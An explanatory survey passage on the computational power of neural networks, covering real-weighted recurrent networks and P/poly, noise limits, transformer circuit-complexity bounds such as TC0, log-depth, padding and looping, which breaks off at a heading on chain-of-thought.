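A real series of models, though, probably cannot be non-uniform in the formal sense, because it is finite. Any finite list of networks satisfies every building rule, since the builder can contain the list. He and Papakonstantinou similarly observe that people use one network or several, never an infinite family. For a single trained network, their theorem means only that running it takes time polynomial in the length of its description. They know of no learning algorithm that uses very long weights to gain extra power, and leave open whether one exists.

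## Can a network of fixed size carry unlimited information in its numbers?

A network of fixed size can carry unlimited information if its weights may have unlimited digits. The digits of a single real number can encode a circuit for every input length, so one recurrent network with a fixed number of units can compute whatever a family of polynomial-size circuits can. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved this in the early 1990s, while studying how a recurrent network's power depends on the kind of numbers allowed as weights.

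Their networks have N units, each holding a value between 0 and 1, and all units update at the same moment:

x_i(t+1) = σ(a_i1·x_1(t) + … + a_iN·x_N(t) + b_i1·u_1(t) + b_i2·u_2(t) + c_i)

Here σ(z) is 0 when z is negative, z when z is between 0 and 1, and 1 when z is greater than 1. The input bits arrive one at a time on the line u_1, and u_2 is 1 until the input ends. Neither N nor the weights a, b and c depend on the input's length. Unlike the parity network, which takes one step per bit, these networks may keep running after the input ends, until a designated unit signals that the answer is ready.

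With integer weights, every unit is 0 or 1, so a network of N units has at most 2^N states. It can therefore decide only *regular languages*, the problems that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, such as parity. With rational weights, the network is as powerful as a Turing machine. With arbitrary real weights it is more powerful still, and in polynomial time it can decide exactly the problems in P/poly.

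### A stack in a single number

In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved that a network with rational weights can simulate a Turing machine with only a constant-factor slowdown. A network of 1,058 units is enough to simulate a universal machine, which can run any program. Siegelmann later reduced this number to 886.

The simulation cuts the machine's tape in two at the read/write head. Each half is a stack, a list in which only the top symbol is accessible, and moving the head takes a symbol off one stack and puts it on the other. A single unit holds a whole stack of bits as a number q in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. If the stack contains 1, 0, 1, 1 from the top down, then

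q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 + 3/256 = 223/256.

The network needs three operations:

- Read the top bit: b = σ(4q − 2).
- Remove it: replace q by 4q − 2b − 1.
- Add a new bit b: replace q by q/4 + b/2 + 1/4.

For q = 223/256, 4q − 2 is about 1.48, which σ cuts to 1, so the top bit is 1. Removing that bit leaves 31/64, or 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64, which encodes the stack 0, 1, 1.

The base-4 code leaves a gap between stacks with different top bits. A stack with 0 on top is encoded as a number between 1/4 and 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top as a number that is at least 3/4. The function σ(4q − 2) rises from 0 to 1 as q goes from 1/2 to 3/4, so it gives the top bit exactly. Ordinary binary has no such gap. The binary numbers 0.0111111 and 0.1000000 are almost equal but have different top bits, and with longer stacks such pairs get arbitrarily close. Since σ is continuous, no fixed network could read the top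 bit correctly in every such pair.

The weights in this construction are a few simple fractions, but q gets longer as the stack grows, and a stack of 1,000 bits takes 2,000 binary digits. A rational network therefore has a finite description and unlimited memory, like a Turing machine. Strobl and colleagues warn that such results make recurrent networks look more powerful in theory than they are in practice, because even a rational number can hold any amount of information.

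### A circuit family in a single weight

Now suppose that one of the stacks starts with an infinite list of bits. Let h_n be 1 if the n-th program halts and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the real number whose base-4 digits encode h_1, h_2, h_3, .... A network with w among its weights can load it into a unit, remove one bit for each input symbol after the first, and read the top bit. If the list began 1, 0, 1, 1, the first four digits of w would give 223/256. On the input 111, the network would remove two bits, going from 223/256 to 31/64 to 15/16 (ignoring the later digits), and then compute σ(4·15/16 − 2) = 1, which would mean that the third program halts. So one fixed network solves the unary halting problem, while the previous construction needed a separate gate for each input length.

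Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) encode entire circuits in the weight to reach all of P/poly in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*. They use base 9 and only the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, again to leave gaps. An 8 marks the start of a circuit, a 6 the start of a level of gates, and a 0 the start of a gate. The next two digits give the gate's type, with 42 for AND, 44 for OR and 22 for NOT. The digits after that, one for each node of the level below, are 4 if the node feeds the gate and 2 if it does not.

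Take a family that starts with a NOT gate for inputs of one bit and an AND gate for inputs of two bits. The codes are 6 0 22 4 and 6 0 42 44. The weight stores each code backwards, so in base 9 it begins

0.8 42206 8 442406 8 …

On a two-bit input, the network shifts the number to the left one digit at a time and counts the 8s. It copies the digits between the second and third 8s, placing each one in front of those already copied, by the rule y → (y + digit)/9. The digits 4, 4, 2, 4, 0, 6 therefore become 0.604244, which is the AND circuit in the correct order.

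Reading a digit takes only four units, because on numbers of this form the first digit of q equals

2·[σ(9q − 1) + σ(9q − 3) + σ(9q − 5) + σ(9q − 7)].

For instance, if q begins with 4, then 9q lies between 4 and 5, so the first two terms are 1, the others are 0, and the result is 4.

The rest of the network treats the copied code as data and evaluates the circuit on the input, as any Turing machine could. This part is the same for every circuit family. The whole network has about 1,000 units, and only the weight that encodes the circuits changes from one problem to another or has to be irrational. To find the n-th circuit, the network must pass over all the earlier ones, which takes on the order of n·S(n)² steps if the circuits have size S(n). Given exponential time, the network can decide any problem, because the weight can hold a lookup table for every input length.

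### Why T steps use only about T digits

A weight with infinitely many digits does not give a network unlimited power in polynomial time, because the network can extract those digits only at a limited rate.

Siegelmann and Sontag prove this by tracking how rounding errors grow. If every value at one step is off by at most ε, every value at the next step is off by at most Kε plus the new rounding error. The constant K depends on the number of units and the largest weight, neither of which changes with the input. After T steps, an initial error has grown by a factor of at most K^T. To keep the answer correct, the rounding errors must be smaller than roughly 1/K^T, which takes about T·log₂K bits. For K = 1,000, a run of 50 steps needs about 500 bits of each weight, and any further bits don't affect the answer.

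The decoding example shows the same thing. Shifting a number one place to the left in base 9 brings up the next digit, but it also multiplies any error in the number by 9.

A polynomial-time network uses only polynomially many digits of its weights. These digits depend only on the length of the input, so they are advice of polynomial length, and a program that receives them can simulate the network step by step. Such networks can therefore compute nothing outside P/poly. Siegelmann and Sontag show that the same limit holds for a wide class of activations other than σ, and even for units that multiply their inputs, which give at most a polynomial speedup.

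### More information, more problems

A weight can be irrational and still carry little information. The digits of √2 never end or repeat, but a short program computes them quickly, so a network with √2 as a weight can decide in polynomial time only what an ordinary program can. In *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997) measure the information in a weight by how many bits a fixed program needs to reconstruct its first n digits in polynomial time. The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, which defines the information in an object as the length of the shortest program that produces it.

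Recovering the first n digits of √2 requires a constant number of bits. Recovering the first n outcomes of an endless series of coin flips requires n bits, up to a constant, because such a sequence has no shorter description. Balcázar and colleagues prove that if f(n) bits are enough to recover n digits of the weights, then polynomial-time networks with such weights decide the same problems as polynomial-time programs given about f(n) bits of advice.

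| Weights | Bits needed to recover n digits | Problems decided in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Integers | constant | regular languages |
| Rational numbers, or numbers like √2 with quickly computable digits | constant | P |
| Numbers with a little hidden information | about log n | P with about log n bits of advice |
| Arbitrary real numbers | up to n | P/poly |

There are infinitely many levels between P and P/poly, each strictly larger than the one before. Allowing (log n)² bits rather than log n makes more problems solvable, and allowing (log n)³ adds still more. To separate two levels, Balcázar and colleagues take a sequence of coin flips and dilute it with zeros until its first n digits contain only as many flips as the higher level allows. A network can store this sequence in a weight and solve problems about its digits. If a network from the lower level could solve the same problems,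 its weights would give a compressed description of the coin flips, and no such description exists.

A weight can also be computable but very slow to compute. If any computable weight is allowed, polynomial-time networks decide exactly the computable problems in P/poly. Allowing these weights corresponds to having a building rule with no time limit.

The halting weight w contains little information by a measure that ignores time. Anyone who knew how many of the first million programs halt could run them all in parallel, wait until that many had stopped, and conclude that the rest never will. This count fits in 20 bits and determines a million digits of w. But the wait can be longer than any bound a program could compute.

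### Noise, and where the digits come from

Digits far to the right are easy to lose. A standard 64-bit number has 53 significant bits, enough for about sixteen digits in base 9. That is enough to store the example's NOT and AND circuits, but almost none of the third circuit. An error of one part in a billion grows large enough to cause a misread digit after about ten shifts.

Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that under any reasonable kind of analog noise, however weak, a fixed-size network recognises only regular languages, even with arbitrary real weights and unlimited time. Their model adds random noise to the network's values at every step and requires only that the network be right with some fixed probability above 1/2. The noise spreads each state into a smooth probability distribution, and a bounded space has room for only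 finitely many distributions that differ noticeably, so the network can do no more than a machine with finitely many states.

Siegelmann and Sontag describe their networks as mildly robust to noise, but they mean only that for each running time T, a small enough error is harmless. The error the networks can tolerate shrinks exponentially as T grows, whereas Maass and Orponen keep the noise level fixed.

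The kind of noise also matters. If the noise never moves a value by more than a small enough amount, a recurrent network can still recognise every regular language with perfect reliability. Maass and Sontag show that under Gaussian noise, which occasionally produces a jump of any size, the network cannot even recognise the strings that begin with 0, because it gradually loses its memory of the first symbol. It cannot recognise parity for the same reason.

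These theorems are a strong argument against building such a machine. But noise removes the extra power of real weights and also destroys the stack that a rational network uses to simulate a Turing machine. Nobody rejects Turing machines because physical memory is finite, since an engineer can always add more, but there is no comparable way to obtain the digits of the halting weight.

The logician Martin Davis found it hardly surprising that arbitrary real weights yield arbitrary languages, since a real number in effect encodes an infinite set of whole numbers. Costa (2002), in *Precision and Turing-computability*, quotes his objection: "Non-computable inputs produce non-computable outputs." In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Davis also points out that no finite amount of data could show that a sequence is non-computable, so no experiment could confirm that a device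 produces non-computable output.

Costa answers that the inputs are ordinary finite strings and that the interesting result is the exact match with P/poly under a time limit. He doesn't claim that anyone could build the machine. Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, goes further and defends real weights as a description of nature. She argues that the planets move according to the exact values of their masses and the gravitational constant, whether or not anyone can measure them. She adds that a network doesn't need infinite precision at any one time, because it could learn the q-th digit of its weights just before the q-th step. A system that keeps adapting might therefore compute more than a Turing machine can.

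Costa is right that the match with P/poly is a nontrivial theorem, but Siegelmann's reply doesn't answer Davis's objection. She grants that rational constants reproduce the planets' behaviour over any finite time, and learning the digits as they are needed still leaves open where they come from. If a program produces them, a program can also do everything the network does. The theorem of Balcázar and colleagues makes Davis's objection precise, since it shows that the network gets from its weights only the advice that somebody put there.

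A probability can contain advice too. UMass Amherst's *Super-Turing Computation*, a summary of Siegelmann's research, describes networks with rational weights and one coin of bias p. The units receive only the outcomes of the flips, 0 or 1, but the network can estimate p by counting them. A million flips determine p to about one part in a thousand, or ten bits, and every two further bits require sixteen times as many flips. In polynomial time the network can therefore recover about log n bits, which places these networks strictly between P and P/poly.

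### Advice in the position encodings

A transformer with fixed weights can receive advice through its position encodings. One bit of advice per input length is enough to solve any unary problem, including the earlier halting example. Strobl and colleagues list several theorems that allow such advice, because the encoding in them can be any function of the position i and the length n.

Positional encodings can supply more than one bit for each input length, because an input of length n has n positions and the encoding of each can contain its own bit. For each length n, we can choose an arbitrary secret string of n bits and put its i-th bit in the encoding of position i. A small transformer can then compare the input with the secret string at every position and accept only an exact match. Unlike the digits of a weight, these bits don't require high precision or a long search, because each is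 stored separately at the position where the transformer uses it.

However, advice doesn't make up for limited computation. Strobl and colleagues study a simplified type of transformer in which each position attends only to a single earlier one. They report that, with arbitrary encodings, it recognises exactly the languages definable by first-order formulas that may use any property of single positions. The secret strings can be defined this way, but parity can't, because first-order formulas define only problems in AC0, whatever facts about positions they use.

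The original 2017 transformer computed its position encodings as sines and cosines of the position i at fixed frequencies. A short formula generates all of them, so they carry no advice.

### Formulas of fixed size that fit every curve

The same trade-off between units and digits appears in the approximation of continuous functions. In the universal approximation theorem, a smaller error requires more units. *Structure of universal formulas* (Yarotsky, 2023) discusses networks of fixed size, including one with sin and arcsin activations that can approximate any continuous function on [0, 1] to any accuracy by changing only its weights.

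The function c·sin(ωx) illustrates how a few numbers can store many values. Suppose N points x_1, …, x_N between 0 and 1 satisfy no linear equation with rational coefficients. As ω increases, the angles ωx_1, …, ωx_N turn like N clock hands at unrelated speeds and eventually come arbitrarily close to any combination of positions. So for any N values, some choice of c and ω makes the function match them almost exactly at these points. The values are stored in ω, which may have to be very large.

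This formula is not universal. It is always 0 at x = 0, and its values on five evenly spaced points can never have the signs +, +, +, −, +. Approximating every continuous function on a whole interval takes a more elaborate network. Yarotsky gives examples of networks with two layers of sine units that can match any values on any finite set of points but cannot approximate every continuous function between them. He calls such models dangerous for learning, because a perfect fit to the training data guarantees little about the rest of the curve.

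The answer depends on the activation function. Yarotsky shows that a fixed-size formula built from arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and sines cannot be universal if the arguments of its sines stay within a bounded range. Without that bound, a sine can oscillate arbitrarily fast given a large enough weight, which lets the network turn the digits of its weights into fine detail in the function it computes.

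With real hardware the effect mostly disappears. Suppose a formula has p parameters of B bits each and must reproduce N independent values, of size up to M, with error ε. Yarotsky notes that

N·log₂(M/ε) ≤ p·B,

because the parameters cannot distinguish more cases than their bits allow. With 100 parameters of 32 bits and an accuracy of one part in a thousand, the limit is about 320 values, however clever the formula.

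### Counting bits instead of neurons

All these cases suggest testing a claim about a fixed-size network by counting the bits needed to specify the network as the inputs grow, rather than its neurons. The count must include everything that enters the computation from outside the input, such as weights, position encodings and the biases of coins. It doesn't include working memory. The stack of a rational network may grow without limit, but the network builds it from the input and a few fixed fractions.

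Digits that a short program can generate quickly should count only as much as that program, or √2 would count as an infinite amount of advice. If the count then stays constant as the input size n grows, the network is a finite program for inputs of every size. If the count grows with n, the network is in effect a family of networks, one for each input size, even if it has only 1,000 units. Counting neurons can also overstate the information needed. The parity network with n gates grows with every added bit, yet a few lines of text specify it for every n.

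## What can a transformer compute in a single pass, and what does growth add?

In a single pass, a transformer runs the whole input through its layers and outputs an answer without writing any intermediate text. With a fixed number of layers, it can solve only problems in TC0, even if the numbers it computes with get more digits as the input grows. If the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length, it can also solve problems that probably lie outside TC0, whereas widening the layers achieves far less.

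### Attention as the proofs use it

The proofs describe a layer more abstractly than with weight matrices. Let h_j be the vector at position j. An attention head has a score function s, which says how much position j matters to position i, and computes

a_i = (s(h_i, h_1)·h_1 + … + s(h_i, h_n)·h_n) / Z_i, where Z_i = s(h_i, h_1) + … + s(h_i, h_n).

A layer usually has several heads. A function f combines their results with the old vector h_i to give the new vector at position i. f includes everything the layer does at each position separately, including the small feedforward network.

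In standard (softmax) attention, s is an exponential, so every position gets some weight. Many proofs instead use *average-hard attention*, which divides the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. For exponents of 5, 2, 5 and 1, softmax attention gives weights of about 0.48, 0.02, 0.48 and 0.01, while average-hard attention gives 1/2, 0, 1/2 and 0.

Softmax and average-hard attention differ more as inputs get longer. Suppose one position's attention score is 3 higher than each of the others. Softmax gives that position 95% of the weight if there is one other position, but only 2% if there are a thousand others. Average-hard attention gives it all the weight at any length, which makes it easier to design a single network that works for every input length.

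### From layers to threshold circuits

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal assume that, for an input of n words, the vector at each position fits into c·log₂ n bits for some constant c. With c = 4, that is about 40 bits for a thousand words and 80 for a million. They then convert the transformer into a threshold circuit, one layer at a time.

Most of the work falls to lookup tables. A table for a function of n bits needs 2^n rows, but a function of c·log₂ n bits needs only 2^(c·log₂ n) = n^c, which is a polynomial. A circuit of depth 3 can hold such a table, with NOT gates first, then one AND gate per row, and then one OR gate per output bit. The circuit for one layer works as follows:

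1. Tables compute the scores s(h_i, h_j) for all pairs of positions at once, in depth 3.
2. Threshold circuits add the n scores for each position i to get Z_i. Adding n numbers takes some constant depth a.
3. Tables divide each score by Z_i and multiply the result by h_j, in depth 3.
4. Threshold circuits add the n weighted vectors, in depth a.
5. Tables compute f, in depth 3.

This makes 9 + 2a levels per layer. Three more levels at the start turn the input symbols and their positions into vectors, so a transformer with ℓ layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)·ℓ. This depth doesn't depend on the input length n. The circuit's size grows with n but stays polynomial, although with c = 4 and n = 1,000 the table for a single score has 10^24 rows.

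Only the two additions need threshold gates. This fits a 2022 result by Hao, Angluin and Frank that a transformer stays within AC0 if every head attends to exactly one position, and so never has to add up n vectors.

So far the argument shows only that the circuits exist. To satisfy a building rule, a program with about log n bits of memory must be able to write them out, including the contents of all the tables. It can run through the rows with a counter of c·log₂ n bits, compute the function for each row, and write the corresponding gates. This works if computing s and f takes memory at most proportional to the length of their inputs, as is true of ordinary arithmetic on short numbers. The position encodings must be just as easy to compute. If the weights are fixed, they can be constants in the program, which then has to remember little more than the current layer, the current position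 and n. If the weights could change arbitrarily with n, there might be no program that could supply them, and the circuits would then exist without satisfying any building rule.

The building rule matters because arbitrary TC0 families can solve the unary halting problem, so a bound by non-uniform TC0 says little about how transformers compare with ordinary programs. With a rule, TC0 has a place in a chain of classes, which *On the complexity of computing Strahler numbers* (2025) gives as

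AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P.

NC1 contains the problems that circuits of depth about log n can solve using gates with at most two inputs. L contains the problems that a program can solve with about log n bits of memory, and NL contains those it can solve with the same memory if it may also guess. Theorists expect TC0 to be smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it.

Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, illustrates the limit with formulas such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). A transformer can check whether the brackets in such a formula match. Deciding whether the formula is true is among the hardest problems in NC1, so no fixed-depth transformer can do it for all formulas unless TC0 equals NC1. The limit applies to sufficiently large inputs, and *The Parallelism Tradeoff* notes that a transformer may well solve such problems on short ones.

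### Stronger versions of the bound

Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved the first TC0 bound, for average-hard attention, without a rule for how the circuits are built. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) added the logspace rule by breaking attention into simple operations. The circuit finds the highest score, marks the positions that reach it, adds up their vectors and divides by their number. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved the bound for softmax attention with log n bits under the stricter DLOGTIME rule, which allows the builder only about log n steps. According to Strobl and colleagues, the proof works by answering questions about single nodes and connections in the transformer and translating them into questions about the circuit.

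All these results limit precision to about log n bits, which left open whether a transformer that computes with exact real numbers could compute more. Chiang largely settled this question. For average-hard attention with rational weights and no layer normalisation (a step that rescales each vector), his proof needs no rounding. Putting n fractions over a common denominator makes the numbers about n times as long, so ℓ layers lengthen them by a factor of about n^ℓ. Their length is still polynomial in n, and threshold circuits can add, multiply and divide such numbers in constant depth.

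Softmax uses exponentials, which are generally irrational, so computing it requires rounding. Chiang proves that the DLOGTIME bound still holds with a polynomial number of bits. It also holds for exact softmax transformers if the gap between their yes and no outputs shrinks no faster than 2^(−p(n)) for some polynomial p. For p(n) = n and inputs of 1,000 words, the gap could be as small as about 10^−301.

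### A ceiling that the prompt can raise

TC0 is an upper bound, so a transformer may still be unable to compute a problem in TC0, or unable to learn it through training. Parity is in TC0, but Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that small transformers could not fit even their training data on it. They attribute this to the training procedure rather than a lack of expressivity. Across the seven theories they tested, predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy.

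*The Parallelism Tradeoff* proves a result in the other direction by putting the circuit in the prompt. For any given depth, a single fixed transformer can evaluate every threshold circuit of that depth if the prompt contains a description of the circuit followed by its input bits x.

A fixed transformer can use a circuit C_n as advice for inputs of length n if the prompt contains that circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal call such a model an *advice transformer* and show that, given the right circuit for each length, it can recognise any language in non-uniform TC0, including the unary halting problem.

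### What if precision stays constant?

A transformer whose precision grows with n is not quite a fixed machine, because its arithmetic needs more digits on longer inputs even if its weights stay the same. The departure is mild, since doubling the input length adds only c bits per vector, and the extra digits serve as working memory rather than advice. In practice, numbers have 16 or 32 bits regardless of input length, and 32 bits can distinguish about four billion positions.

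A transformer with constant precision cannot count exactly. Suppose its numbers have 8 binary places and it must decide whether a string of 1,000 bits contains more ones than zeros. If the string has 501 ones, the average of its bits is 0.501, which rounds to 0.5, the same value as for 500 ones. A ninth place would separate these two cases, but any fixed number of places fails once the string is long enough.

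*Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) describes a logic that can express every language a fixed-precision transformer can recognise without masking, that is, when every position can attend to every other. No formula of that logic defines the language of strings with some number of 0s followed by equally many 1s. This language is in uniform TC0, so these transformers cannot recognise every language in TC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* reports that fixed-precision transformers with constant width, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, recognise exactly the languages that first-order formulas can define using two variables and the order of positions.

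### Universal approximation needs a new network for each length

A well-known theorem seems to contradict this, but its network is chosen only after the sequence length n and the permitted error are fixed. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) proves that transformers can approximate every continuous function from sequences to sequences on a closed and bounded domain. Each layer has only two attention heads of size 1 and four hidden units, whatever the sequence length.

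The proof rounds the input to a grid with spacing δ. Attention layers then give every position a number that identifies both the position and its whole context, so the word "I" gets different numbers in "I am happy" and "I am Bob". Finally, feedforward layers go through these numbers and replace each with the desired output, which makes the network essentially a lookup table spread over many layers.

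For a sequence of n vectors of length d, the construction needs on the order of n·(1/δ)^(dn) layers. With single numbers as inputs (d = 1) and a spacing of δ = 0.1, a sequence of length 10 needs about 10^11 layers, and adding one more element multiplies this by about 11. Yun and colleagues show that no construction could do much better in the worst case, because approximating an arbitrary continuous function requires storing that many values. The position encodings also depend on n, because training sets a separate column of numbers for each position.

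So the theorem doesn't conflict with the TC0 bound, which applies when the number of layers stays fixed as n grows. The theorem averages the error over the domain, so it isn't a uniform approximation theorem in the sup-norm sense, and the network may be far off on a small set of inputs.

### Depth that grows like log n

A machine with a fixed number of states can recognise a regular language by reading the n symbols of a string one by one, but the same computation can be done in fewer sequential steps. Every symbol acts as a function from states to states, and reading a string composes these functions. Neighbouring functions can be combined in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, so a string of 1,000 symbols takes ten rounds. For parity, a 1 means "flip" and a 0 means "keep". On 1011, the first pair combines to "flip" and the second to "keep", and these combine to "flip", so the number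 of 1s is odd.

Parity doesn't need this method, because counting the 1s in constant depth is enough. Other regular languages are harder because the order of the symbols matters. One example is tracking five objects as a long list of instructions rearranges them. This problem is among the hardest in NC1, so fixed-depth transformers can't solve it at every length unless TC0 equals NC1.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can recognise any regular language if its depth grows like log n, where n is the input length. Their transformer repeats a block of eight layers log₂ n times, rounded up, using the same weights each time, and then applies nine final layers. In each repetition, some positions combine their neighbours' results and the others stay inactive. To work out which positions are active, the transformer has to divide position numbers,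 and they show that seven layers can do this for numbers no larger than the current position. An earlier construction by Liu and colleagues also had logarithmic depth but needed different weights for each input length.

If every layer may have its own weights, the weights can encode the round number, and most of the division becomes unnecessary. This gives a family of transformers with 4·⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, which is 85 layers for a million symbols. For the same input, the looped transformer runs through 169 layers but stores only 17.

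By the same formula, a transformer with 32 layers, as in some smaller language models, can recognise any given regular language on strings of up to 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers can do so on strings of up to 262,144. The paper's introduction gives these limits as 107 and about 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding. The construction guarantees these lengths, but a better design might handle longer strings.

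The second problem is *graph connectivity*, which asks whether a path leads from one vertex to another. For directed graphs, it is among the hardest problems in NL. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer keeps a table of which pairs of vertices are connected by a path of at most a certain length. The table starts with only the edges. In each round, the transformer adds the pair (i, j) if the table already has paths from i to k and from k to j for some vertex k. This doubles the maximum path length covered, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000 vertices.

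This takes 18 + 2·⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 32 layers are enough for 128 vertices and 80 for about two billion. But the input must include n³ blank tokens, one for every triple (i, k, j), which is about two million tokens for 128 vertices and 10^28 for two billion. For large graphs, the limit is therefore the number of tokens.

### An experiment on depth and width

Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training needs as much depth as the theory suggests. Each input is a sequence drawn from the 60 even permutations of five objects, and at every position the model must give the combined effect of all the permutations so far. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of length up to 1,024. One series of models varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers at a width of 512, and the other varied the width from 128 to 1,024 at a depth of 6 layers.

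For each model they recorded n*, the last position at which it was at least 95% accurate, and they kept the best of several training runs. Two lines fit the results well:

- layers = 4.8·log₂ n* − 15.8, with r² = 0.93 (an r² of 1 would be a perfect fit);
- n* = 7.2·log₂(width) − 41.7, with r² = 0.98.

Doubling the length therefore requires about five more layers, which is between the four needed by the construction with separate weights and the eight needed by the looped one. Doubling the width, by contrast, adds only about seven positions. Both lines give about 23 positions for the configuration the two series share, which has 6 layers and width 512. The first line gives about 310 positions at 24 layers. On the second line, reaching 310 positions with 6 layers would take a width of more than 10^14. This is a long extrapolation from only four widths, but the difference is so large that its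 exact size hardly matters.

The theory predicts the same contrast. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer stays in logspace-uniform TC0 if its depth is fixed, its width grows polynomially in n, and a logspace program can compute its weights. Unless TC0 equals NC1, a fixed-depth transformer would need width that grows faster than any polynomial to solve the permutation task at every length. Without the condition on the weights, a polynomial-width family could solve some undecidable problems but probably still not the permutation task, because most theorists expect that task to lie outside even non-uniform TC0.

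### Padding and looping

Padding adds blank tokens to the input, which contain no information but give the transformer more positions at which to compute in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that average-hard-attention transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many blank tokens recognise exactly the languages in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. The upper bound was already known, and the paper shows that padded transformers can recognise every language in the class.

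The proof describes TC0 as the class of languages that logical formulas can define with the quantifiers "there is a position i", "for all positions i" and "for most pairs of positions i and j". If a formula has k variables, n^k blank tokens are enough, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables.

A transformer can check whether a string of length 10 has positions i < j that both contain a 1 by using 100 blank tokens, one for each pair (i, j). The token for i = 3 and j = 7 looks up the symbols at positions 3 and 7 and checks the condition. To determine whether some j works for i = 3, it then attends to all ten tokens with i = 3 and averages their results, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The average is at least 1/10 if some j works and 0 otherwise, so the token compares it with 1/20. Another layer does the same for i. "For most" works the same way with a threshold of 1/2. The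 transformer's depth depends on how deeply the formula being checked nests its conditions, but not on the length of the string.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that, for every d ≥ 1, padded transformers that loop a block of layers about (log n)^d times recognise exactly TC^d, under the logspace building rule. TC^d is the class of problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size and depth about (log n)^d can solve. TC^1 already contains the hard regular languages, graph connectivity and the evaluation of Boolean formulas. Together, the TC^d classes make up NC, the problems that many processors can solve very quickly in parallel. Most theorists believe that NC is smaller than P. If so, looping (log n)^d times is not enough, for any fixed d, to solve the hardest problems in P, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit.

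In the proof, the transformer itself builds the circuit C_n for its input length, writing it in its padding tokens, and then evaluates it level by level. The same weights do both for every n. The transformer can build the circuit because about log n loops are enough to solve graph connectivity, and with padding this extends to every problem in NL, including anything a logspace program can compute.

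### Which choices change the class?

Before 2026, exact results existed only for particular combinations of attention, width and precision. London and Kanade, for example, had covered padded softmax transformers whose width grows like log n. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, from May 2026, covers most of the other combinations. It shows that for padded transformers built under the logspace rule, the class depends only on the depth and on whether the precision is constant or grows. Constant precision gives AC0, or AC^d with loops, and growing precision gives TC0, or TC^d with loops. Increasing the precision beyond about log n bits does not enlarge the class.

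These results assume that each position has room for at least about log n bits (the width multiplied by the precision), enough to tell n positions apart. Above this minimum, extra width makes no difference. In one construction, a position that must find position m stores the two numbers √(1/m) and √(1 − 1/m). The dot product of two such pairs is largest when both belong to the same m, so attention can pick out the right position. But for m = 1,000 the largest dot product exceeds the next largest by only about 10^−10, and the transformer needs around 33 binary places to distinguish them. Precision can therefore replace width, but width cannot replace precision, because even a very wide transformer with constant precision remains in AC0.

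The choice between softmax and average-hard attention doesn't matter for these families either, but softmax has to become sharper as n grows. The paper treats sharpness as a parameter that the builder computes for each length. It remains open whether a softmax transformer with completely fixed parameters can do the same.

Padding probably lets a transformer compute more. An unpadded transformer of modest size compares each position with every other, so its work grows roughly like n², while TC0 includes circuits whose size grows like n¹⁰ or n¹⁰⁰. The paper therefore conjectures that unpadded transformers cannot solve some problems in AC0 or TC0.

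### Old weights and new weights

Padding and looping give a transformer more computation without adding parameters. The number of padding tokens and loops depends on n, just as the recurrent network for parity takes more steps on longer strings, but apart from its growing precision, the transformer is the same network for all inputs. Adding width or new layers requires new weights, so it produces a family of networks.

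| What grows with n | Growth rate | Weights | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | log n | same | within TC0 (DLOGTIME) |
| Precision and padding | log n; polynomial | same | exactly TC0 (DLOGTIME) |
| Precision, padding and loops | log n; polynomial; (log n)^d | same | exactly TC^d |
| Precision and width | log n; polynomial | new | within TC0 (logspace) |
| Precision, padding and number of layers | log n; polynomial; (log n)^d | new | exactly TC^d |
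| Width and padding, with constant precision | log n; polynomial | new | exactly AC0 (logspace) |

The building rule is in brackets where it might affect the class, and d is at least 1.

At constant depth, using new weights for each input length may bring a small advantage, because logspace-uniform TC0 might be larger than the DLOGTIME-uniform class that a single padded transformer reaches. This advantage disappears once the depth grows like log n. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* shows that, at such depths, a logspace-uniform family with (log n)^d separately weighted layers solves exactly the same problems as a single network that loops (log n)^d times. The two differ only in the resources they need.

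The permutation experiment supports only the version with new weights. Merrill and Sabharwal trained a separate model for each depth, and no two layers shared weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether training would find the looped transformer that works at every length.

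## What changes when a transformer writes out intermediate steps?

With polynomially many intermediate steps, a single transformer with fixed weights can solve exactly the problems in P, and a family of transformers can solve exactly those in P/poly. In a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, appending each token to the input and running the same layers again on the longer sequence. A *chain of thought* is intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. If the chain has t tokens, the layers run t extra times, and each run can use everything written so far. Merrill and Sabharwal expect chains to be more powerful than the padding and looping of the last section, but also slower, because the model must produce the tokens one after another.

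### A Turing machine in the chain

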